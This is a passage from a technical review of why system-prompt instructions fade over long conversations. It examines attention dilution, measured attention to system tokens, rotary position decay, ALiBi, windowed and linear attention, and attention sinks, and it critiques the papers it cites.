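If all the competing logits are the same distance $g$ below the top logit, then $\Lambda = \ln n / g$, which is the logarithmic rule. Other arrangements of logits give other rates.

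Their experiments with trained models also gave different results. Qwen-7B-Chat best predicted text beyond its training length with a multiplier that grew as $(\ln n)^2$ or slightly faster. But when they repeated Nakanishi's experiment with adjustable multipliers, a power of 0.4 to 0.5 fitted best. Nakanishi's curve included a constant term and theirs didn't, which may explain part of the difference, but no single correction for length suits every head.

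### Length or competition?

For prompts too, $g$ depends as much on the later messages as on the prompt itself. Gao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a question, a passage that contained the answer and many passages that didn't, then measured logit advantages directly in the 1% to 2% of heads that do most to retrieve information. In these heads, the answer passage had an average advantage of about 7 to 10 over repeated filler such as "The grass is green", but only 2 to 3 over Wikipedia passages on a related topic.

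When 100,000 tokens follow a 500-token prompt, the same head can give the prompt most of its attention or very little: an advantage of 7 to 10 gives the prompt a share of 85% to 99%, and an advantage of 2 to 3 gives it 4% to 9%. These figures are only illustrative, because a system prompt differs from a passage that answers the current question.

A small amount of related text can draw more attention away from the prompt than a much larger amount of filler. On average, a token from a related passage added about 340 times as much to the softmax denominator as a token of filler. If a tenth of the distracting text is related, that tenth accounts for 97% of what the distracting text adds to the denominator. Accuracy also fell mostly early when Gao and colleagues replaced filler with related passages in a context of 128,000 tokens. Replacing the first tenth caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss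 in accuracy on one set of questions.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the effects of length and content even more cleanly. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the same sentence at the end. Qwen2.5-1.5B was correct in at least 96% of trials with up to 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence around the statement. When Liu filled the same space with similar statements, some about other nouns and some giving the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

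In five models of up to 3 billion parameters, the attention left on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while the logarithm of the text's length explained 2% to 8%. The relationship had a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the right answer's probability hardly fell until attention on the statement dropped to about 0.35, roughly half of what it received in a short text, and then it fell quickly. If instructions behave the same way, a system prompt could lose a lot of attention before it had less influence on the output, and then lose that influence within a few rounds.

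These results don't prove that lost attention caused the errors, because Liu never changed attention directly. Most of the damage came from statements that gave the river a rival code. Such a statement takes attention from the correct one, but it also supplies a wrong answer, and either effect could produce the error. The equivalent in a conversation would be a message that contradicts the system prompt, not just a long one.

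In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) kept one supporting fact fixed, added up to 4,000 tokens of background text, and tracked the fact's attention mass and its rank among all the tokens. Tracking both helps to distinguish the two kinds of loss. Weak filler would lower the mass but not the rank, since a token drops in rank only when others outscore it. Both fell, so some background tokens received more attention than the fact. Attention to other text may still be useful, though. In ordinary documents, the researchers found that a longer context required heads to keep more tokens but also improved the models' predictions.

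Differences in competition for attention could also explain why, in Gamage's experiments, tool descriptions made models break more rules than a similar amount of neutral material did.

### Heads that escape dilution

A head can keep attending to a prompt through a long conversation if the prompt's keys are distinctive enough for its queries. For example, if a head's query looks for the language to write in, an instruction to answer in French may match it far better than thousands of tokens about bicycles do. But the query has to match the instruction at every word of every reply, whatever the topic. A persona is probably harder to protect, because it should affect the tone, vocabulary and opinions in each sentence, and almost any later message also contains information about those that competes with the prompt. No published measurement gives $g$ for a persona prompt, so this is a conjecture.

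Another way to avoid this dilution is to change the attention function. Veličković and colleagues point to sigmoid attention, which scores each token separately, so adding a token doesn't automatically take weight from the others. They add that such designs make it harder for a head to rank tokens against each other.

A limited window also caps dilution, since the number of competing tokens can't exceed the window's size. With a window of 4,096 tokens and an advantage of 3, a 500-token prompt keeps at least 74% of the weight while it is entirely inside the window.

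## What do measurements of attention to system tokens show?

In the few published measurements, an early instruction receives a smaller share of attention as a conversation goes on. But the most detailed measurement covers a single attention head, and others average over so many heads that they could miss a change in the important ones. Some papers attribute the system prompt's loss of influence to fading attention without measuring attention.

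### One head in LLaMA2-7B

Li and colleagues generated 12 conversations with LLaMA2-7B and tracked the attention mass on the system prompt, $\pi(t)$. They plotted it for the tokens the assistant wrote, in the 11th head of layer 24, which is one of the model's 1,024 heads (32 layers with 32 heads each).

Attention to the system tokens stayed roughly level within a reply but dropped sharply between replies, once the user's message had joined the context.

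Uniform attention would produce a different curve. Suppose a 100-token prompt comes before messages of 100 tokens each, starting with the user's. The prompt's share would fall from 50% to 33% during the first reply, and then to 25% during the user's second message. The share should therefore fall more during the reply than during the message after it, but in this head it barely falls during replies. For the share to stay level during the first reply, the prompt's logit advantage $g$ has to rise by about 0.7, because the text after the prompt doubles in length. Xiang attributes the decline to uniform attention, under which the prompt's share shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ whatever the pattern of the dialogue. That may describe the trend over a whole conversation, but it doesn't fit the plateaus.

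The measurements link attention to behaviour only loosely. Li and colleagues measured attention in LLaMA2-7B but drift in LLaMA2-chat-70B, which is ten times larger and has extra training for chat. They also tested the chat version of LLaMA2-7B, which gave the system prompt more attention than the base model did, but that attention still decayed. Li and colleagues say their result shows only that falling attention and drift occur together.

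### The cone argument

Li and colleagues use geometry to explain the plateaus and drops. A convex cone is a set of vectors that contains every positively weighted sum of its members. It spreads out from one point, like the beam of a torch. Earlier research had found that the vectors inside neural networks tend to lie in a narrow cone.

The argument assumes that the embeddings of the system prompt's tokens lie in or near a cone with few dimensions. When the model writes a token, each head multiplies the vectors of earlier tokens by its value and output matrices and adds the results together, using attention weights that are always positive. If those matrices keep every vector in the cone inside it, the sum is also in the cone. The same reasoning applies at every layer. In the simplified model, the final vector becomes the next token's embedding, so the reasoning also applies to everything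 the model writes afterward.

The theorem allows for some error. If the prompt's vectors stray from the cone's dimensions by at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of their length, and the cone lies within an angle $\theta$ of a central direction, then generated tokens stray by at most

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\epsilon^2 + \cos^2\theta\,(1-\epsilon^2)}}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\theta = 60°$, this is about 0.2, however long the reply gets.

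User text doesn't come from this process, so its tokens can point outside the cone, and a cone that includes them has to be wider. If the user's text raises the number of dimensions from $d_1$ to $d_2$, the prompt's cone takes up at most on the order of $\epsilon^{d_2-d_1}$ of the wider cone's volume. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, each extra dimension cuts that bound by a factor of ten. Li and colleagues treat this fraction as similar to the prompt's share of attention, which would explain why the share drops after each user message.

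The simplified transformer has no feed-forward or normalisation layers, and it feeds its final vector back as the next embedding instead of picking a token from a vocabulary. The condition on the matrices is also strong, because a head that subtracts the content of earlier tokens, for example to avoid repeating a word, would violate it.

According to a companion result, if user tokens pointed in random directions, the cone would almost certainly fill the whole space after slightly more than $4D$ of them, where $D$ is the number of entries in each vector. For LLaMA2-7B, $D = 4{,}096$, so that would take over 16,000 tokens, four times its context window. The window holds only 4,096 tokens, and a cone built from that many vectors or fewer can't fill a space of 4,096 dimensions.

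A bigger problem is that the proof uses only one fact about attention weights, that they are positive. The theorem holds whether the prompt's share of attention falls from 50% to 1% during a reply or stays level, so it can't explain the plateau. Li and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap, noting that they compare the cones without tracking how tokens are distributed inside them.

The plateaus and drops may have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve cones. A head that attended to the user's words but little to the model's own would produce the same pattern. Giving the model the same text twice, labelled once as the user's and once as its own, would help to separate the two explanations. If changing the label changes the attention pattern, the head is responding to roles and not just to the direction of the vectors.

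### Later measurements

*Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025) tested how well models that converse in speech keep to an instructed speaking style, such as slow or fast, over four replies. In one open model, Step-Audio 2 mini, it also measured the average share of attention each reply gave to the instruction.

| Share of attention on the instruction | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
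| "Speak slowly" | 8.55% | 1.70% | 0.90% | 0.59% |
| "Speak fast" | 8.30% | 1.51% | 0.85% | 0.56% |

Dilution alone predicts a fall of almost exactly this shape. If the instruction's logit advantage stays constant, the ratio of attention on everything else to attention on the instruction grows in proportion to the amount of other text. For the slow style, that ratio is about 11, 58, 110 and 168. It rises by a similar amount each round, as it would if each round added about the same number of tokens. But the replies got shorter, which suggests that attention fell somewhat faster than dilution alone would explain. These averages can't confirm or contradict the plateaus in LLaMA2-7B, because there is only one average per reply.

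Lin and colleagues conclude that the loss of attention "closely aligns" with the loss of style, but almost any two quantities that fall over four replies will seem to align. The model followed the speed instructions less often after the first reply, by an average of 27 percentage points. When the researchers asked the model to name its style before the fourth reply, it was still right 57% of the time for the fast style and 66% for the slow one. The attention figures may not carry over to system prompts, because the instruction was in the first user message and most of the models they tested followed such instructions much less well from a system message.

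In *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking*, Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to copy relevant earlier messages into its reasoning before it answers. They measured how much attention the answer gave to the retrieved text, averaged over layers, with and without this training. They report that attention to any single earlier turn "inevitably" decreases as the dialogue grows. Part of that decrease may be arithmetic, since they rescale each row of their chart. If the shares in a row add up to one, the average share per turn falls as turns are added. They measured attention to facts from earlier turns, not to a system prompt, so their results are limited evidence about standing instructions that apply to every reply.

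Some papers make claims about attention without attention data to support them. *Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes failures in long conversations to the "pollution", "dilution" and "drift" of attention. It also states that standard attention gives every token equal weight, which is wrong because the weights depend on how well each key matches the query. The study measured the quality of replies and how well they followed instructions. Mistral-7B's adherence score rose from 5.76 to 8.18 with software that kept lasting instructions in a separate block and filtered the rest of the history.

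The same software scored only 1.95 without the separate block, but this is not evidence of fading attention. The low score reflects deletion, because the filter can leave an old instruction out of the input altogether. In another comparison, dropping all the model's earlier replies gave a higher score than keeping them (7.89 against 6.63). The shorter text could explain this, but so could the absence of earlier rule-breaking replies that the model might have imitated. In the revised version of *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer only a "working hypothesis" that the way software assembles the context contributes to the problem.

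A measurement of attention to the "prompt" may cover more than the system prompt. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of attention falls on the prompt when an agent chooses an action, with the rest on the reasoning it has just written. This prompt includes the instructions, the whole interaction history and the latest feedback, so the system prompt's share could be tiny. The paper also argues that the prompt gets more attention than its length implies, because over half of the most-attended positions are in it. That would follow only if the prompt held less than half of the tokens, but the paper describes it as much longer than the reasoning.

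Training can move attention towards the system prompt. In *HIPO*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy the user only as far as the system prompt allows, and found that the models gave system tokens more attention as their compliance improved. Each test had one system prompt and one user message, so the result doesn't show what happens over many rounds. The training also changed the models' other weights, and any of those changes could have improved compliance.

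### Why attention weights can mislead

A token's effect depends on both its attention weight and the size of its value vector. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the marker that opens the system message and 10% to the word "French". If their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2, the marker contributes a vector of length 0.06 and "French" contributes one of length 0.2. If the marker's weight falls to 20% during the conversation while the weight on "French" stays at 10%, the prompt's attention mass falls from 70% to 30%, but the contribution of "French" is unchanged.

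The first tokens in a context, where the system prompt usually sits, often draw heavy attention whatever they contain. Dangal and Shakya (2026) found this effect in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* when they measured average attention at distances of 5 to 100 tokens. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, attention was about 90% lower at 80 tokens than at 5. At 100 tokens, where their sampling could land on the first token of the text, it jumped to 3.7 times its level at 5.

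Different layers also attend to different kinds of token. In a 32-layer model, *LayerCake* (2025) found that punctuation received the most attention in the first five layers, after which attention shifted towards words that carry meaning. An average over all layers would count attention to a full stop in layer 2 the same as attention to "French" in layer 12.

Averages over heads can hide even more. Suppose only 10 of a model's 1,024 heads read the instruction. Each gives it 60% of its attention, while every other head gives it 20%. If the other heads fall to 2%, the average drops from 20.4% to 2.6%, even though the heads that read the instruction haven't changed. If those 10 heads fall to 5% instead and the others stay at 20%, the average only drops from 20.4% to 19.9%, but the model may have lost the instruction. Such specialisation is plausible because Gao and colleagues found that 1% to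 2% of heads did most of the information retrieval.

Researchers have argued for years over whether attention weights explain what a model does. As Dangal and Shakya recount, Jain and Wallace found that changing the weights in text classifiers often had little effect on the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this didn't rule out attention as an explanation. Those studies mostly used text classifiers rather than models that generate text.

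Dangal and Shakya added a fixed amount to the attention logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of small language models, which raised average attention to those tokens by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at long ones. The researchers conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing and doesn't drive it. Their test didn't involve instructions. It is also too weak to establish their conclusion, because they confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, and because changing every head the same way may help some and disrupt others.

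The paper also argues that a steeper fall in attention doesn't predict worse retrieval, but in its main comparison the model with the steeper fall did retrieve less accurately. Attention fell more steeply in LLaMA-3.2-1B than in OPT-1.3B, and LLaMA was worse at picking out the right name from 80 tokens back (58.5% against 84%). Better evidence for the claim is that both models got more accurate as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, although average attention fell over the same range. This evidence is also uncertain, because the longer gaps put more space between the right name and the distractors, which may have made the name easier to pick out.

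### What a sound measurement would report

A sound measurement would give the attention mass for every head and find out which heads carry the instruction, for example by switching heads off and checking whether the model still follows it. It would count the first token and the role markers separately from the words of the instruction. It would also include the value vectors, by reporting the size of what each head adds to the hidden state from the prompt:

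$$c(t) = \Big\lVert \sum_{j \in \text{prompt}} a_{tj}\, W_o v_j \Big\rVert$$

Here $W_o$ is the head's output matrix. This still measures only the direct path, and a large vector may be unrelated to the instruction.

Token counts are just as important, because anyone can use the lengths of the prompt and the later text to compute $g$ and see whether attention fell only because the text grew or also because the head came to favour other tokens. The results also depend on how a study combines token weights into a score for each message. *Tokengeist* (2026), a method for tracing which earlier messages shaped a reply, scores whole sentences to reduce the noise from spikes on punctuation. It then gives each message the score of its highest-scoring sentence, so a long message can't score highly just by adding up many small weights.

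Attention and compliance data should come from the same model and the same conversations, with a value for every token so that plateaus and drops are visible. Lin and colleagues came closest, with both kinds of data from one model, but their single average per reply hides differences between attention heads and changes within each reply.

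## How much does distance itself weaken attention to the prompt?

Distance can weaken attention to the prompt beyond the loss from dilution. With rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most current models use, the size of the additional loss depends on which parts of its queries and keys an attention head relies on. Contrary to a common belief, RoPE doesn't always weaken distant matches. Some other designs guarantee a loss, either by subtracting a penalty for every token of distance or by using layers that can't attend to the start of a long conversation.

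### One rotating pair

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced RoPE, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a plane. Before the head compares a query at position $t$ with a key at position $j$, RoPE turns the query's arrow by $t\theta$ and the key's arrow by $j\theta$, where $\theta$ is a fixed angle per token, in radians (a full turn is about 6.28).

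The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Rotation leaves the lengths alone, so the pair contributes

$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\varphi + (t-j)\theta\big)$$

to the match, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the arrows before rotation. The two positions matter only through their difference.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.01 and the two arrows start out pointing the same way. At distance 0, the pair adds as much to the match as it can. At 157 tokens, the arrows are a quarter turn apart and the pair adds nothing. At 314 it reduces the match as much as it can, and at 628 it is back where it started. A single pair's contribution therefore rises and falls with distance instead of steadily fading. Models usually leave the values unrotated, as Li notes, so distance changes how much weight a token gets but not the content the head takes from it.

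### Fast and slow pairs

A head with $d = 128$ has 64 pairs, each with its own speed. With $\Delta = t - j$ for the distance, the full logit is

$$s(\Delta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{i=0}^{d/2-1} |q_i|\,|k_i| \cos(\varphi_i + \Delta\theta_i), \qquad \theta_i = b^{-2i/d}$$

The number $b$ is called the base. Su and colleagues used 10,000, and Llama 3 uses 500,000. The fastest pair always turns by one radian per token, and a larger base makes all the others slower. A pair's wavelength, $2\pi/\theta_i$, is the number of tokens it takes to make a full turn.

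In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) calculated how far the two extreme pairs turn over 32,768 tokens with a base of 500,000. The other rows in this table follow from the same formula.

| Pair | Wavelength in tokens | Turns over 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 6.3 | 5,215 |
| 16 | 167 | 196 |
| 32 | 4,443 | 7.4 |
| 48 | 118,000 | 0.28 |
| 63 (slowest) | 2.6 million | 0.01 |

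The fast pairs can distinguish neighbouring tokens, but at long range their contribution changes sign every few tokens. The contribution of the slow pairs is almost the same whether the system prompt is 60 or 6,000 tokens away.

### The original decay argument

Su and colleagues wanted distant tokens to have a weaker connection, and argued that RoPE provides this. Let $h_i$ be the product of the query's and the key's $i$-th arrows, written as complex numbers. It depends on the content of the two tokens but not on where they are. Let $S_j$ be the sum of $j$ arrows of length 1, each turned by the angle that the corresponding pair reaches at distance $\Delta$. Su and colleagues proved that

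$$\Big|\sum_i h_i e^{\mathrm{i}\Delta\theta_i}\Big| \le \Big(\max_i |h_{i+1}-h_i|\Big) \sum_i |S_{i+1}|$$

The first factor on the right depends only on content and the second only on distance. At distance 0, all the unit arrows point the same way, so $S_j$ has length $j$. At larger distances, they point in different directions and partly cancel. In Su and colleagues' plot, which stops at about 250 tokens, the average length of the $S_j$ falls from around 20 to around 8.

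This upper bound falls with distance, but the score can stay level or even rise beneath it. The bound can also be too high to matter. Suppose there are 64 pairs and every $h_i$ equals 1. The largest step between neighbours is then also 1, because the proof adds a zero after the last pair. When the $S_j$ have an average length of 8, the bound allows a total of 512, but 64 terms of size 1 cannot add up to more than 64. The bound restricts the score only for other kinds of content, such as when the $h_i$ shrink steadily towards zero from the fastest pair to the slowest.

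### Why decay isn't guaranteed

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* that decay is unlikely to be the main reason RoPE works. The usual demonstration of decay sets every entry of the query and key to the same number, so the two start out aligned and rotation can only lower their score. If they start out misaligned, rotation can bring them into alignment, which raises the score as distance grows.

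They proved that for any query and any distance $r$, some key gets its highest weight at exactly that distance. One such key is a copy of the query with each arrow turned in advance to cancel the rotation over $r$ tokens, so that every cosine equals 1 at distance $r$. They also proved that if the entries of the query and key are independent draws from a bell curve, the expected score is zero at every distance, so the average score does not decay.

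Neither result gives much reason to expect a system prompt to keep receiving as much attention as the conversation grows. A key whose score peaks at a distance of 6,000 tokens scores lower at 6,001, and every new token moves the prompt farther away. The result for random vectors concerns unrelated tokens, which don't match at distance 0 either. The prompt's influence depends on good matches staying good, but Barbero and colleagues accept that the score of an aligned query and key falls with distance.

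Barbero and colleagues' measurements of Gemma 7B, a Google model with 128 pairs per head, are more relevant. The length of a pair's arrows limits how much that pair can affect the score, so they measured these lengths and averaged them over ten Shakespeare quotations. In every layer, the slowest pairs had by far the longest arrows. The value vectors, which don't rotate, showed no such pattern, so they attribute the pattern to RoPE. They report consistent results for Llama 3.1 8B.

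The fast pairs mattered mostly in the first and last layers, where some heads attended purely by position, for example always to the previous token. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow pairs carry meaning because rotation disturbs them least.

If a head matches "French" only on the slowest-rotating pairs, a distance of 10,000 tokens weakens the match very little. With a base of 500,000, pairs 48 to 63 each keep at least 86% of an aligned match at that distance. At 100,000 tokens, however, pair 52 has turned by 134 degrees and lowers the match score. Barbero and colleagues proved that pairs used to carry meaning in this way can't stay reliable over arbitrarily long contexts.

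### A relevant token against a random one

A narrower form of the decay claim survives these objections. Men and colleagues derived it in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024): a head's preference for a token similar to its query over a random token shrinks with distance. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CoPE*, state it as a theorem. Take a query and a random key whose entries are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a similar key that equals the query plus some noise. At distance $\Delta$, the similar key's expected lead, before the division by $\sqrt{d}$, is

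$$2\sigma^2 \sum_{i=0}^{d/2-1} \cos(\Delta\theta_i)$$

The sum starts at 64 when there are 64 pairs, and falls as more pairs turn far enough to cancel each other. Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, studied the same average for graphs written out as text, where linked items can end up far apart. For distances well above 1 and well below the base, they found that the fraction of the match that remains is roughly

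$$r(\Delta) \approx 1 - \frac{\ln \Delta + 0.577}{\ln b}$$

The table uses their exact integral, which also covers longer distances. The integral treats the pairs' speeds as a continuous range, so the values in a real head with 64 pairs would scatter around those in the table.

| Distance in tokens | Match remaining, base 10,000 | Match remaining, base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 43% |
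| 10,000 | −4% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 8% |

With $\sigma = 1$ and a base of 500,000, the similar token's lead falls from 128 at distance 0 to about 32 at 10,000 tokens and 10 at 100,000. The scores of random tokens have a standard deviation of about 11 at every distance, so at 100,000 tokens many of them would outscore the similar token.

The loss from distance could be almost as large as the loss from dilution. Suppose an instruction's match produces a logit of 10 at distance 0. As the distance grows from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the logit falls from 4.3 to 2.5, which cuts the instruction's weight relative to an unrelated token by a factor of about 6. Over the same range, the amount of later text grows tenfold, so dilution cuts the ratio of the prompt's share of attention to everything else's by a factor of 10.

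These calculations assume that every pair contributes equally to the match, which isn't true in Gemma 7B. A head that relies on slow pairs loses less than the table suggests, and one that relies on fast pairs loses more. Loveland and colleagues found that average logits between linked items fell sharply with distance in a real model, and that attention was weaker when the model answered wrongly. The link with wrong answers is only a correlation, and the drop with distance may have occurred partly because the model learned to favour nearby text for reasons unrelated to rotation.

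Developers can slow the decay by raising the base. Men and colleagues derived a minimum base for each context length. They found that a model with too small a base can still predict long text well but lose the ability to retrieve information from far back. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) adds an upper limit, because if the base is too large, the slowest rotations become too small for the computer's number format to represent.

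Li, Ren and colleagues also tested whether changing the encoding would change performance. Their method, CoPE, gradually reduces the lowest frequencies towards zero, so the slowest pairs hardly turn at all. They trained models on contexts of 64,000 tokens with and without this change and kept everything else the same. At 8,000 tokens the two scored almost the same on summarisation (29.8 with CoPE and 29.2 without), but at 64,000 tokens CoPE scored 30.9 and ordinary RoPE 11.1.

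This is good evidence that rotation can cause long-range failures, even within the trained length, but not that slower rotation always helps. Abruptly cutting off the same frequencies reduced the summarisation score at 64,000 tokens to 6.9, although it improved question answering.

### When the preference reverses

The preference for the relevant token can also change sign. Suppose a query prefers "French" in the system prompt to "bicycle" when both are close by. Now move both keys to the same distance $m$ and compare their scores again:

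$$D(m) = S_{\text{French}}(m) - S_{\text{bicycle}}(m)$$

Wherever $D(m)$ is negative, the head attends more to "bicycle", although neither word has changed. Wu and colleagues call this semantic reversal and measure the fraction of distances in a context window at which it happens. The idea comes from *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, an earlier 2026 paper by Du, Harris and colleagues. According to Wu and colleagues, that paper describes four ways RoPE-based attention can fail. Its analysis relied on regularity assumptions about queries and keys, whereas Wu and colleagues allow any fixed query and key from a trained model, including pairs of very unequal strength.

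Over a long window, the fast pairs' combined contribution to $D(m)$ behaves like random noise with a mean near zero and a variance of about $U^2/2$, where $U^2$ is the sum of those pairs' squared strengths. Suppose the slow pairs favour "French" by a steady 2 logits. The noise then reverses the preference at about 8% of distances if $U$ is 2, and at about 24% if $U$ is 4. In a longer window, more pairs turn often enough to act as noise, leaving fewer to keep the preference steady.

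A head can't do without its fast pairs, because it needs them to tell neighbouring positions apart. Wu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, there is a context length beyond which a given preference will either reverse too often or become too insensitive to position.

This theory applies only partly to a system prompt. It compares two keys at the same distance, but in a conversation the instruction is far away and many of the tokens competing with it for attention are recent. It also covers only one head in one layer. To apply it, Wu and colleagues take queries and keys from a real run and calculate what their scores would be at other distances, but a query the model produced 6,000 tokens later would differ in content as well as distance.

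They then tested the theory by strengthening, weakening or freezing the fast pairs in selected heads, without retraining. Accuracy rose by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 25 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But they tried several settings for each task and reported the best result on the same examples. Even then, only about 64% of the tasks improved. The results show that rotation affects some long-context answers, but they probably overstate how much.

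### Changing the distance but not the length

In an ordinary conversation, the prompt gets farther away as the context gets longer, so distance and dilution are hard to separate. Because RoPE's positions are only numbers fed into a rotation, researchers can change them without adding or removing text, as Zhang, Ping and colleagues (2026) did in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*.

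They started from the number of pairs that have not yet made a full turn. With a base of 10 million, this is about 53 of 64 pairs at 100 tokens but only 30 at 32,000. Their method runs the model once to find the sentences most relevant to a question, then runs it again with new positions. The slow pairs keep the usual positions, but on the fast pairs each irrelevant token advances the position count by less than one, which brings the relevant sentences closer to the question.

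In one of their tests, NoLiMa, the model must find facts that share few words with the question. This is a fair analogy for following a system prompt, which seldom shares words with the user's latest request. Averaged over contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, NoLiMa accuracy rose from 28.5% to 46.1% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 18.6% to 35.6% in Granite-3.3-8B. In both models, accuracy on two sets of more ordinary questions rose by one point or less.

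The softmax contained the same number of tokens throughout, so a shorter context can't explain the gain. Closeness may explain only part of it, because squeezing irrelevant tokens into almost the same position also blurs their order, which Zhang and colleagues suspect makes them less distracting. STRING, an older method that changes long distances regardless of the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score only to 33.1%.

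### A measured curve

Xiang measured how attention to a prompt changes with distance in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model that uses RoPE. If only dilution mattered, attention to a prompt of $P$ tokens would fall as $1/(P+t)$ after $t$ later tokens, or roughly as $1/t$. The measured attention followed this curve on average up to 2,048 tokens, but oscillated around it by about 30%.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, a $1/t$ decline has a slope of −1. Over five successive doublings of $t$ from 64 to 2,048, the measured slopes were −0.94, −0.42, −1.25, −1.38 and −0.64. A steady distance penalty would have made all five steeper than −1, but three were shallower. Xiang suggests that the oscillation occurs because rotating pairs cancel each other, but hasn't matched its period to RoPE's frequencies.

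An oscillation of 30% changes the logit advantage $g$ by only about 0.3, less than half the increase needed to offset one doubling of the later text.

The layer favours nearby text. The prompts were about 30 tokens long, so under uniform attention the product of $P+t$ and the attention mass on the prompt would stay near 30. The measured product was between 6 and 11, but it showed no lasting decline from 64 tokens onwards. In the second layer, the product rose from 12 to 17 between 128 and 2,048 tokens, so attention to the prompt fell slightly more slowly than it would from dilution alone. These measurements cover two early layers of one small model, and a head that attends to instructions in a deeper layer could behave differently.

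The combined effect of many layers is also hard to infer from a single layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found in a theoretical model that RoPE causes much weaker decay within a layer than an explicit distance penalty does. Across layers, the causal mask works against this decay by giving early tokens more influence.

### An encoding that does penalise distance

ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, lowers the logit directly. Press and colleagues introduced it in *Train Short, Test Long* (2021). It uses no rotation. Each head subtracts a fixed amount for every token of distance:

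$$s_{tj} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m\,(t-j)$$

Each head has its own slope $m$, which training doesn't change. In a layer with eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256. Even in the head with the gentlest slope, a token 6,000 positions back loses about 23 logits, which makes its weight about 15 billion times smaller. The instruction to answer in French would need an enormous advantage in content to overcome that, so its influence would have to come mainly by relay.

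The penalty helps with ordinary text prediction. Press and colleagues compared encodings by perplexity, a measure of prediction error. As inputs grew from 1,024 to 1,424 tokens, perplexity rose from 19.3 to 21.3 with rotary encoding but fell from 18.7 to 18.3 with ALiBi. However, a model can have good perplexity without using the start of its input, because most words are predictable from recent text. Men and colleagues found that models with a small base predicted text well but failed at retrieval.

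### Layers that can't see the prompt

Sliding-window attention imposes a stricter limit, because a prompt outside the window gets no direct attention. If the window is 1,024 tokens and the system prompt ended 6,000 tokens ago, its content must pass through at least six sliding-window layers to reach the newest token, and in each layer it competes for attention with everything else in the window.

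Several recent models mix the two kinds of layer to save memory and computation. Google's Gemma 3 (2025) has five sliding-window layers, each with a window of 1,024 tokens, for every full-attention layer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models (2025) alternate full-attention layers with sliding-window layers that have a window of 128 tokens. Cohere's Command A (2025) has three sliding-window layers with rotary encoding before each full-attention layer, and the full-attention layers have no position encoding. In these models, once the system prompt is farther back than the window, only the full-attention layers can attend to it directly.

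It isn't clear that windowed attention makes drift worse. Gemma 2 27B alternates between layers with full attention and layers with a window of 4,096 tokens. In Robinette and colleagues' 50-round conversations, the early instruction was usually outside the window in half of the model's layers. But between 10 and 50 rounds, Gemma's compliance with style rules fell by almost exactly the same proportion as Llama 3 70B's, and Llama has full attention in every layer. The two models differ in many other ways, and conversations only slightly longer than the window are a weak test of the window's effect.

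Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, goes further. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention and the other 24 attend to the whole context. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that a linear-attention layer keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a separate key and value for each token, with a gate that controls how much of each part to forget. These layers can lose information about the system prompt because later text changes their only record of it.

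Kimi K3's 24 full-attention layers still store the prompt's keys and values, and the model has no position encoding. So for a given query and key, the logit in those layers is the same at a distance of 60 tokens as at 600,000, though dilution still reduces the prompt's share of attention as the conversation grows.

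## Why do attention sinks at the start not protect the prompt?

The first token in a context often gets more attention than all the others together, yet instructions a few tokens later still lose influence as the conversation grows. Both can happen because heads attend to the first token for its position, not its content. A token that draws heavy attention but contributes little content is called an attention sink. The sink usually comes before the instructions, so the causal mask prevents it from containing any information from them.

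### Four tokens that keep a model fluent

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) discovered the effect in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* while trying to save memory so that a model could run indefinitely. They stored keys and values for only the most recent tokens, and the model broke down as soon as the first few tokens were dropped. The table shows Llama-2-13B's perplexity on a book of 65,000 tokens.

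| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

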